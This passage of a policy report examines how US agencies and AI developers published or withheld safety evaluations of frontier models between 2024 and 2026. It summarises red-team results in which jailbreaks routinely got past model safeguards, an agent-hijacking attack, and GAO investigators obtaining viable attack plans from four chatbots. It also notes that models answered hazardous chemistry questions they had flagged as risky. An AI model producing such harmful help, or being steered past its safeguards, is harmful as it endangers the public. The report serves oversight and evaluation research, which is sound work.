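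NIST's announcement did not mention publication, leaving open whether a company could review a report before release, how long a review could take and whether the company could refuse publication. Jackson (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A company that disliked a report could therefore withhold its next model without breaking a contract, which gave CAISI a reason to avoid surprising developers, whatever the memoranda's terms on publication.

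### The October 2024 memorandum divides the testing

Two months later, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made CAISI the developers' main point of contact in government and the lead for voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Other agencies were to build up "complementary voluntary classified testing" in their own fields.

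| Who tests | Subjects | Secrecy of the tests | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own; also privacy, discrimination and free expression | Unclassified | The developer, the National Security Advisor and other agencies; a yearly report to the President |
| The NSA, through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber operations | Classified | CAISI, as far as secrecy rules allow |
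| The Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified | CAISI, as far as secrecy rules allow; a yearly report to the President |
| The Energy Department, in a pilot project with expertise from Homeland Security | Chemical and biological weapons | Classified | CAISI, as far as secrecy rules allow |

The memorandum set short deadlines. CAISI had 180 days to try to test at least two models before their release, if developers cooperated. The NSA had 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly and systematically. The Energy Department was to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The department would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that could make it more capable.

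This arrangement mainly separated institutions and data. The subjects still overlapped, since CAISI and the NSA would both test cyber abilities. CAISI led the unclassified tests on chemical and biological weapons and helped plan the classified ones. Only nuclear testing was entirely outside its responsibilities. A finding about a model's hacking skill could therefore come from an unclassified test, a classified test or both, and an official would have to determine which before CAISI could publish it.

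Nobody was required to publish test results. The Biden administration did order the publication of other material, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. CAISI had to issue guidance for developers on testing their models. The Defense Department, the FBI, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency were to publish unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities where appropriate. The National Science Foundation was to try to convene universities and scientific publishers to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical AI models. The testing provisions did not forbid CAISI from publishing its test results, but it had no order to cite if a superior objected.

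The memorandum also made it possible for secrecy to spread to CAISI through shared test results. Every agency that tested AI systems had 30 days to share its results with CAISI, subject to the usual protections for classified and controlled information. CAISI would also tell a developer if any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety. A CAISI employee who read a classified result might face pre-publication review. An unclassified summary would avoid that review but might leave out details that would improve an open test.

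Another provision directed the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI affects declassification, because AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted data. This may have made agencies more cautious about redaction. An agency that takes the risk seriously has grounds to withhold a whole evaluation that it might once have released with the sensitive passages removed.

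### TRAINS brings the agencies together

In November 2024 CAISI set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring civilian and classified AI testing together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI chaired it. The first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

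The taskforce's members were to work together to develop new evaluation methods, assess national security risks and red-team AI systems, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. Their subjects included conventional military capabilities, which the memorandum had not assigned to CAISI. The taskforce outlasted the administration that created it, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

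Having a civilian chair gave CAISI a say in how the taskforce worked, but the meetings also exposed CAISI staff to colleagues whose knowledge came from classified work. This raised the risk of classification by compilation, because the taskforce was meant to get people with different knowledge to work on the same tests.

### Two joint tests that reached the public

CAISI and UK AISI tested two models together in late 2024 and published long technical reports on both. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November, 28 days after its release. Their report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. The institutes gave each developer their first findings before the model was released.

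Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried the model on a few practice tasks to find faults in their own prompts and software, corrected these, and then ran the full set. For many tasks they turned the model into an agent, a program that works in repeated steps. The model read a description of the task and proposed a command, the testers' software ran the command on an isolated computer, and the model received the output before choosing its next step. In CAISI's cyber tests on o1, the agent could exchange up to 100 messages in each of ten attempts at a challenge. The main score was the share of challenges the model solved at least once.

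The main figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In each case the comparison is with the best other model in the same test.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
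| UK AISI: cyber tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model stood far above those already available. The main exception was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model solved. Some of the smaller differences mean little. In the o1 report, the upgraded Sonnet scored 35 per cent on the 40 public cyber challenges, up from 32.5 per cent a month earlier, a difference of one challenge. Its apprentice-level score on UK AISI's tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent, but that level had only 13 tasks in the o1 report. Readers can see how fragile these scores are only because the institutes published so much detail, which also lets them correct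 a mistake in the o1 report. One summary line gives o1 an apprentice-level score of 46 per cent, while the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36.

The institutes also published findings that a developer might have preferred to withhold. CAISI got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI also used some private jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST softened this by adding that other developers' systems had similar weaknesses.

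UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports, saying it was not publishing them "at this time". CAISI published biology results from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. These results were safe to publish partly because the questions test ordinary research skills and do not ask for help with a weapon, which also makes them weak evidence about whether the model could help someone make one. UK AISI gave no reason for withholding its findings, so it is unclear whether its tests came closer to weapons, drew on secret knowledge or were not ready.

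CAISI relied on public test sets in every subject. UK AISI used 47 cyber tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. The private tasks were meant partly to model plausible misuse and partly to stay out of training data. In the o1 report, UK AISI named and briefly described a few of its tasks, such as breaking out of a restricted part of a computer system, and rated their difficulty. This gives other researchers an idea of what the test measured without revealing the test itself. None of UK AISI's tasks reached the level of a state's own hackers, and only two required expert skill.

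Cleared agencies took part in the testing without stopping publication. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how NSA and CISA specialists read logs of the models' attempts at CAISI's cyber challenges. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and on what the models could do in real attacks. Experts from the NIH and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. CAISI could publish the cyber scores because the challenges were public and the scores did not depend on anything secret. This was probably the most successful separation of data in CAISI's first two years, though the test needed little secret knowledge.

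The institutes also withheld judgement on the models, telling readers of both reports not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate for release. This caution was reasonable because they had worked during a limited period of access and covered only a few kinds of risk. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model still had to draw their own conclusion, but other researchers received the methods, the scores and a plain account of which tasks were private.

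OpenAI's account of its safety testing for o1 mentions the government evaluations but, according to OpenAI, omits their results. Without the institutes' separate report, the public would have known that two governments had tested o1 but not what they found.

### A NIST study that stayed unpublished

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise through its ARIA programme with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways to make leading systems misbehave, and NIST never released the results.

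One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The participants had written a report on the weaknesses they found and the attacks they used, but it was not published. The public learned of it in August 2025 from the magazine WIRED. The blogger dated the decision not to publish to January 2025, the month the presidency changed hands, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

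The evidence that NIST withheld the report is strong, because it comes from someone who helped write it, but the evidence about the motive is weaker. The Decoder relays a report that political pressure kept the study private, while that person only hints at this. Safety may also have been a reason, since a list of 139 working attacks could help people misuse systems that were still in service. But NIST could have described the kinds of attack and how often they worked, and sent the details to the companies. CAISI and UK AISI had done something similar with Sonnet's safeguards two months earlier.

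Neither account mentions classification. The 40 researchers worked at a conference and did not need secret government information to attack an AI system. NIST apparently stopped the report without a formal secrecy decision, so there was no decision to challenge. A member of the public could still request the report under FOIA, but would first have to know it existed.

NIST ran the study outside its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it offers little evidence about whether developers blocked reports and more about the choice to house AI testing in a standards agency. NIST's long tradition of publishing did not get the 139 findings published, even though the work was unclassified and outside researchers had done much of it.

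### After 2024, developers disclose more of the results

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to lead evaluations related to national security.

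The companies became an important source of information about what CAISI found in American models. OpenAI published examples of its work with CAISI and UK AISI, including security tests of whole products and joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. In one case, reported by CyberScoop, researchers combined software vulnerabilities with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in half their attempts. OpenAI had also given UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and test models without guardrails. At about the same time, Anthropic described its cooperation with the two governments.

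This kind of disclosure is useful because the developer can explain how it repaired the fault, which a government tester may not know, and can wait to publish until the repair is in place. But a developer has little reason to describe a weakness it could not repair, or a disagreement with the testers over how serious a weakness was. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a few success stories how often CAISI's testing led to nothing.

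CAISI did publish findings about a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, concluding that its AI lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. CAISI had practical reasons to publish this more readily than a report on an American model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need a confidential agreement to get access and did not risk losing the developer's cooperation. The conclusion also suited a government that wanted American AI to lead the world. The finding may still be right, but it does not show that CAISI was equally free to publish an unwelcome one about an American company.

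CAISI also continued to publish research on testing methods. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws lessons from a contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan and British partners, in which people competed to find new attacks on AI models and their defences. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 CAISI asked for public comments on draft practices for automated testing. That spring CAISI also began work with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating systems while keeping data confidential. General methods are easier to publish than results because they need not reveal anything about a particular unreleased model.

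### More than 40 evaluations, and few public ones

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so five leading American developers now gave CAISI early access to their models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the change followed Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The White House, which had previously removed AI security reviews as too burdensome, was now considering compulsory ones.

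NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, and CAISI deserves credit for giving a total. Some of the evaluations covered advanced models that their developers had still not released.

The known public results, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek, make up less than a tenth of the 40 evaluations in the figure NIST gave. NIST did not define what it counts as an evaluation. If each subject area counts separately, the Sonnet test supplies four evaluations and the o1 test three, and DeepSeek brings the total to at least eight. DeepSeek may not belong in the 40, because NIST gave the figure while describing work under its agreements with developers. Further public reports would raise the share, but even ten would leave more than 30 evaluations unpublished.

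There were probably good reasons to keep some of those 30 evaluations private. A report on an unreleased model would expose a company's plans, and a failed test run may not be worth writing up. But NIST did not say how many evaluations involved classified information, how many the developers wanted to keep confidential and how many it had not written up. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI was protecting a few secrets or keeping evaluations private by default.

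According to the announcement, the agreements would help CAISI and the companies share information, lead to voluntary improvements in products, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. None of these purposes requires telling the public anything. The 2024 announcement didn't promise publication either, but it mentioned advancing "the science of AI safety", which is hard to do without publishing.

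Three things made the new evaluations harder to publish. Developers frequently supplied reduced-safeguard models, whose answers may be hazardous. Evaluators from across government could take part and gave regular feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording allows this without requiring it. Even so, the arrangement moved away from the 2024 memorandum, under which CAISI led the unclassified tests and other agencies ran the classified ones. CAISI's agreements with developers now covered both kinds of work, so the division between them fell within individual projects.

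Cybersecurity Dive reported that Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, responded that CAISI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for". He argued that a test of a model's abilities is only as good as the account of possible attacks behind it. CAISI could publish that account in general terms without releasing the tasks or the scores, and outside researchers could then point out attacks that the centre had overlooked.

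The announcement was online for less than a week. The Commerce Department had removed it by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. It took away the official source for the number of evaluations, but it kept nothing secret, because the page contained no test results and news organisations had already reported its contents.

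### Who could stop a report

CAISI had no law of its own to protect its work. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing, but none had passed by May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. The Commerce Secretary had already changed its name and directives without new legislation. A later secretary or the White House could change its publication policy in the same way.

Its leadership was no more secure. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become its director. He was removed after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. No report has linked his removal to a publication. But the next director would know how quickly the White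 House could replace someone it did not trust, and might hesitate to release a report that embarrassed it.

CAISI's staff therefore seem to have had more control over what a report said than over whether it appeared. In late 2024 they chose public test sets and published awkward findings about two important companies within a month of release, with the NSA's experts involved. They could do this only because their superiors allowed it. The unpublished NIST study suggests that superiors could withdraw their consent within weeks, and no rule required anyone to announce that they had. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

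## Methods for publishing around a secret core, 2024 to 2026

An evaluator with permission to publish still has to describe a test without giving away its secret parts. Between 2024 and 2026, US agencies, AI companies and academics tried or proposed several ways to do this. Experts can convert secret knowledge into a harmless form and share that version. A government and a company can build a test together under a contract, and the company can publish the test. Testers can also publish a test's design but hide its questions, compute a score without showing each other their data, or announce a conclusion but withhold the method.

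### Turning nuclear secrets into warning signs

Anthropic could not easily judge alone whether its Claude models would help someone build a nuclear weapon, so it asked the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for help. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic, the NNSA and the department's national laboratories then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. Anthropic had begun using it on a limited share of Claude's conversations by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

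The NNSA's knowledge reached the classifier in stages:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from attacking Claude to write a list of indicators. These are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to have it.
3. Anthropic built the classifier from the list. It also used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless.
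4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

The synthetic prompts let the NNSA protect classified information and Anthropic protect its users' conversations, because they contained neither. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

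In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts it missed, which made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test. Concerning prompts were therefore about 73 per cent of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if the total was just over 300. A classifier that wrongly flags between 3 and 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20.

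Such a low false-positive rate matters because very few real conversations are dangerous. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. If it flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would also raise 999 false alarms, more than ten for every concerning conversation it caught.

The classifier raised some false alarms once it was in use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own staff, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave these examples but no error rates for real conversations.

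The public learned how Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier and how it scored. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it did not publish the indicators or the prompts. An academic could copy the procedure with indicators from textbooks, but could not check whether the resulting classifier flags the same conversations as the original. Only people with the NNSA's knowledge can judge whether the indicators cover the dangers that matter.

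Anthropic's account also leaves out what the NNSA learned in its year of testing about Claude's ability to help someone make a weapon. The method let Anthropic describe a safeguard publicly while the government evaluation behind it stayed private.

### A chemistry test built under a joint contract

Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026. It developed the test with CAISI under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. They had announced the partnership in February 2025. Scale had already measured models' knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity that people could use for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national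 security subject to begin with.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can make useful or harmful material.

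Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. With 600 questions, chance alone can move a score by about four points either way, so a gap of 17 points is very unlikely to be luck, but two models a few points apart may be equally good. A score of 50 per cent is harder to interpret because FedScoop does not report the question format. A model could get 25 per cent by guessing if each question offered four possible answers, but almost nothing if it had to write its own.

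The findings on safeguards are probably more useful to safety researchers. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Sehwag's team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could act on this result without seeing any of the questions.

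Scale kept the test data private. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said the models had never seen the questions and that "the data is held out". This protects the test, but outside researchers cannot check whether the experts' answers are right or whether the questions measure what Scale claims. FedScoop does not report whether researchers can apply for access.

It is also unclear who approved the release. Fenkell said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but FedScoop does not report whether CAISI reviewed the text or could have refused publication. The parties to a CRADA can settle this in advance, for instance with a deadline such as the 90 days MIT gives its industrial sponsors. DualChem came out four months after White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. Officials may have approved it as an exception or regarded it as Scale's publication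 rather than CAISI's. Either way, the joint contract gave the work a second possible publisher, which an evaluation by CAISI alone would not have had.

CAISI also buys tests. In October 2025 it selected Signature Science (2025) for an ordering agreement worth up to $3 million to develop benchmarks, or standard tests, of models' chemical and biological abilities. A company that makes a test to order probably has less say over its release than a partner in joint research.

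Scale is independent of the government, but it has a commercial reason to publish DualChem and present it favourably. It sells testing to public and private customers, and Fenkell said it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. Readers who cannot see the questions have to allow for this commercial interest.

### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a way to keep questions private without requiring as much trust. Their hybrid benchmark keeps its content private and makes its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining the results into one score. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect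 that ability.

Keeping test questions private guards against contamination, which happens when a model has seen the questions during training. Truong and colleagues cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems it was given but none of ten recent ones. Contamination is harder to prevent for AI models than for students, who forget most questions and rarely share the rest. Most commercial models run on the developer's computers, so a tester has to send the developer every question, and the developer could record it.

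Hiding part of a test can also change how developers prepare for it. Truong and colleagues draw on economic models in which an evaluator sets the scoring rules and a developer then decides where to spend its effort. If a safety test covers chemistry and hacking, but the developer knows that only the chemistry score will count, it has little reason to improve the model's behaviour on hacking. If the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between a rule that favours chemistry and one that favours hacking, a cautious developer will work on both. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which random choice can beat the best fully disclosed rule when the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which subject it finds easier.

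The SAT, an American university entrance exam, shows that the public can accept a test with secret questions. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions strictly secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Outside specialists also check the results for bias. Anyone who doubts the test can examine this evidence without seeing the questions.

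NIST has used a similar division for years to test face-recognition systems. It runs every company's system on the same private images, which it often keeps secret even after the evaluation. It publishes its protocols and a detailed report of how each system performed. Truong and colleagues rate trust in these tests as high, partly because NIST is neutral, though they find NIST reveals little about the specific tasks. NIST's experience suggests that a government body can regularly publish unflattering results about named companies while keeping the test data private. Face recognition is an easier case, however, because the test images don't contain instructions for making a weapon.

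Truong and colleagues place Scale's SEAL leaderboards close to the opposite extreme, with private questions and only a broad description of what they measure. They warn of conflicts of interest when the same company writes a benchmark, tests models on it and sells access or advice. The public knows somewhat more about DualChem than about SEAL, but a true hybrid would also need published evidence that people who score well on its questions can do the chemistry that worries the government.

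A public design lets outsiders write new questions on the same subject and see whether models rank in the same order. If the rankings are very different, the two tests are probably measuring different things. But outsiders cannot recompute the original score, especially since Truong and colleagues would hide the scoring thresholds too. An evaluator could let others check its past marking by releasing questions it no longer uses. This would work for face recognition or programming, but a question about making a nerve agent stays dangerous after the evaluator retires it.

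### Computing a score on data that neither side reveals

A hybrid benchmark hides its questions from the public, but the developer of a commercial model may still see them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this difficulty using sets. Let P(M) be the information that a model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R(E) the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P(E) be the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R(M) the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P(M) overlaps with R(E) or P(E) overlaps with R(M), and it is a mutual privacy problem if both pairs overlap.

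An agency may want to test a reduced-safeguard model with secret questions about chemical weapons. The agency needs access to the model, which the developer does not want to hand over, so P(M) and R(E) overlap. The developer runs the model on its own computers and needs the questions as input, but the agency wants to keep them private, so P(E) and R(M) overlap too. Sending the questions to the developer exposes them, while giving the model to the agency risks the theft of something that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

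The problem has already affected which tests an evaluator can use. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, has one set of questions that is semi-private and another that its makers keep fully private. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set, because testing it meant sending the questions to OpenAI.

Cryptography can compute a result from two inputs while keeping both secret. An AI model produces its answers through a vast number of multiplications and additions, so a method for multiplying secret numbers can in principle run the whole model. Suppose a toy model is a single number, 3, which only the developer knows, and the evaluator's question is the number 4. The developer and evaluator want to learn the product without telling each other their numbers. They do their arithmetic on a clock with 101 hours, so 101 counts as 0 and 113 counts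 as 12.

1. A helper picks two random numbers, 60 and 25, and gives 60 to the developer and 25 to the evaluator. Their product is 1,500, which is 86 on the clock. The helper splits 86 at random into 50 and 36, and gives 50 to the developer and 36 to the evaluator.
2. The developer subtracts 60 from 3 and announces the result, which is 44 on the clock. The evaluator subtracts 25 from 4 and announces 80.
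3. The developer multiplies 3 by the evaluator's 80 and adds 50. The total is 290, or 88 on the clock.
4. The evaluator multiplies 25 by the developer's 44 and adds 36. The total is 1,136, or 25 on the clock.
5. They add 88 and 25 to get 113, which is 12 on the clock, the product of 3 and 4.

The evaluator has seen the number 44 but learns nothing from it about the developer's 3. The helper chose 60 at random, so every possible model number was equally likely to produce 44. The same is true of the evaluator's question and the 80.

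The answer can still reveal the question. A developer who learns that the product is 12 can divide it by 3 to recover the question, 4. The two sides therefore need to keep each answer split between them and reveal only a total. If the questions were 4, 7 and 2, the total would be 39, and the developer could work out only that the questions add up to 13. A real evaluation would reveal an overall score and keep the individual answers hidden. This protects both sides, but it removes the transcripts that a specialist would read to judge whether the model's help was realistic.

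The calculation also does not guarantee that the two sides supply honest inputs. A developer could enter a safer model than the one it plans to release. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators check which version they tested without learning how it works. Someone would still have to check that the identifier belonged to the model in use. The helper must also be honest, because sharing the random numbers with either side would expose the other's secret. More elaborate methods don't need the helper but require more computing, and the computing load is already heavy when a model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

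Hardware may be more practical than cryptography. A developer and an evaluator can load the model and the questions into a sealed part of a chip that runs an agreed program and releases only the agreed result. This is much faster, but both sides must trust the chip's maker and check the program. Bucknall and colleagues discuss both approaches and conclude that current arrangements for testing commercial models do too little to protect privacy, particularly the evaluator's.

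CAISI's project with OpenMined, which began in March 2026, addresses this problem. OpenMined develops software for studying data without seeing it, but Edwards does not say whether the partners chose cryptography, sealed hardware or something simpler. If the work succeeds, CAISI could test more models with better questions. The public would see the results only if CAISI and the developer agreed to release them.

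### A public warning with the prompts removed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested public chatbots without asking their developers and published its conclusions but not its methods. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

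GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used chatbots, according to MeriTalk (2026): ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. In spring 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get each chatbot to help plan the attack. All four resisted at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information. The investigators got past these safeguards and got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

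The investigators then checked the plans. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that investigators also visited proposed targets, where they found that one map had roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have blocked an attacker's view. One chatbot had proposed attacking an event on a date when no event was taking place. GAO judged the plans "largely viable" but did not test every instruction.

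The 61-page report includes the scenarios, summaries of the conversations and letters from the companies. GAO withheld the prompts, the ways around the safeguards and the instructions for the attacks. It also withheld which chatbot had which scenario, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that GAO feared disclosure would help other people reproduce the experiments. Scientists normally publish their methods so that others can repeat their work, but GAO gave up a good deal of scientific value to reduce the risk that the wrong people would do so.

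In its letter, OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside sources. Without the transcripts, readers cannot settle that dispute or judge how much ChatGPT helped. Anthropic's letter asked whether AI gave the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its task. The report therefore shows that a determined user could get dangerous information from these chatbots, but not how much they increased the danger that user posed.

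The sample was also very small, with one test for each of the four chatbots. GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the products. Even if the tests counted as repeated trials of one method, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent. The small sample has little effect on the main conclusion, since even one success shows that the safeguards can fail, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether next year's models are safer.

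Developers had a better chance of repeating the work than outsiders did. OpenAI said it reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, and that the model generally refused more and gave safer answers. The report includes no outside confirmation of this. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Giving the details to the companies and only the conclusions to the public is a sensible way to get a fault fixed, but it leaves the companies as the main source of evidence that the fix works.

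The report came out at least five months after the tests, and Google pointed out that the tests had involved earlier models. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" at GAO over whether to release the report at all. He thought staying silent would mean ignoring the danger.

### What outsiders could repeat, and who has to agree

With these methods, outsiders can compare models much less closely than they could with the joint reports that CAISI and UK AISI published in late 2024. Those reports included 40 public cyber challenges, so anyone could run another model on the same challenges and compare the scores.

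| Method | What leaves the secret side | Who checks it | What an outsider could repeat | Who must agree to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier | Indicators and example prompts, for Anthropic; accuracy figures, for the public | The NNSA | The procedure, with indicators from open sources | Anthropic and the NNSA |
| DualChem | Overall scores and findings about refusals | Scale's experts and reviewers | A similar study with new questions | Scale, and perhaps CAISI |
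| Hybrid benchmark | The design, evidence for it and the scores | Anyone can check the design; the owner checks the questions | A new test of the same ability | The benchmark's owner |
| Private computation | An agreed total, such as a score | The two sides, if their inputs are honest | The calculation, with other data | The developer and the evaluator |
| GAO's chatbot test | Conclusions, scenarios and summaries | GAO and the experts it consulted | The scenarios on current models, with new prompts | GAO |

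Hybrid benchmarks offer researchers the most, because researchers can learn from a good public design how to build an equivalent test and what result would count against the original. Private computation could eventually add proof that a particular model earned a particular score on a particular set of questions. The two would work well together, since researchers could use the published design to interpret the score, and the computation would make the score harder to fake.

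All of these methods still require a gatekeeper's approval to publish, however well they hide sensitive details. For example, according to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter said that NIST withheld a study of 139 attacks on AI systems to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. If these accounts are right, hiding the details of the attacks better would not have led NIST to release the study, because those details were not the reason it was withheld.

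If an evaluator can publish a test's design and scores without its secret questions, an official who cites those questions has a weaker case for withholding the whole evaluation. Publication also depends on who has to approve it. Anthropic and the NNSA had a successful safeguard to announce, and Scale hoped to build its test again for other subjects, so all three had reasons to agree to publication. GAO answers to Congress and tested products that anyone can use, so it was able to publish findings that four large companies had reason to dislike. It could not have tested an unreleased model in the same way.

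## The United States from June to December 2026: a classified process and a halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. A week later the press reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The halt may not have been a consequence of the order, which mentions neither CAISI nor its reports. The order's testing provisions cover only cyber abilities, while CAISI also tested for biological and chemical risks.

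### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

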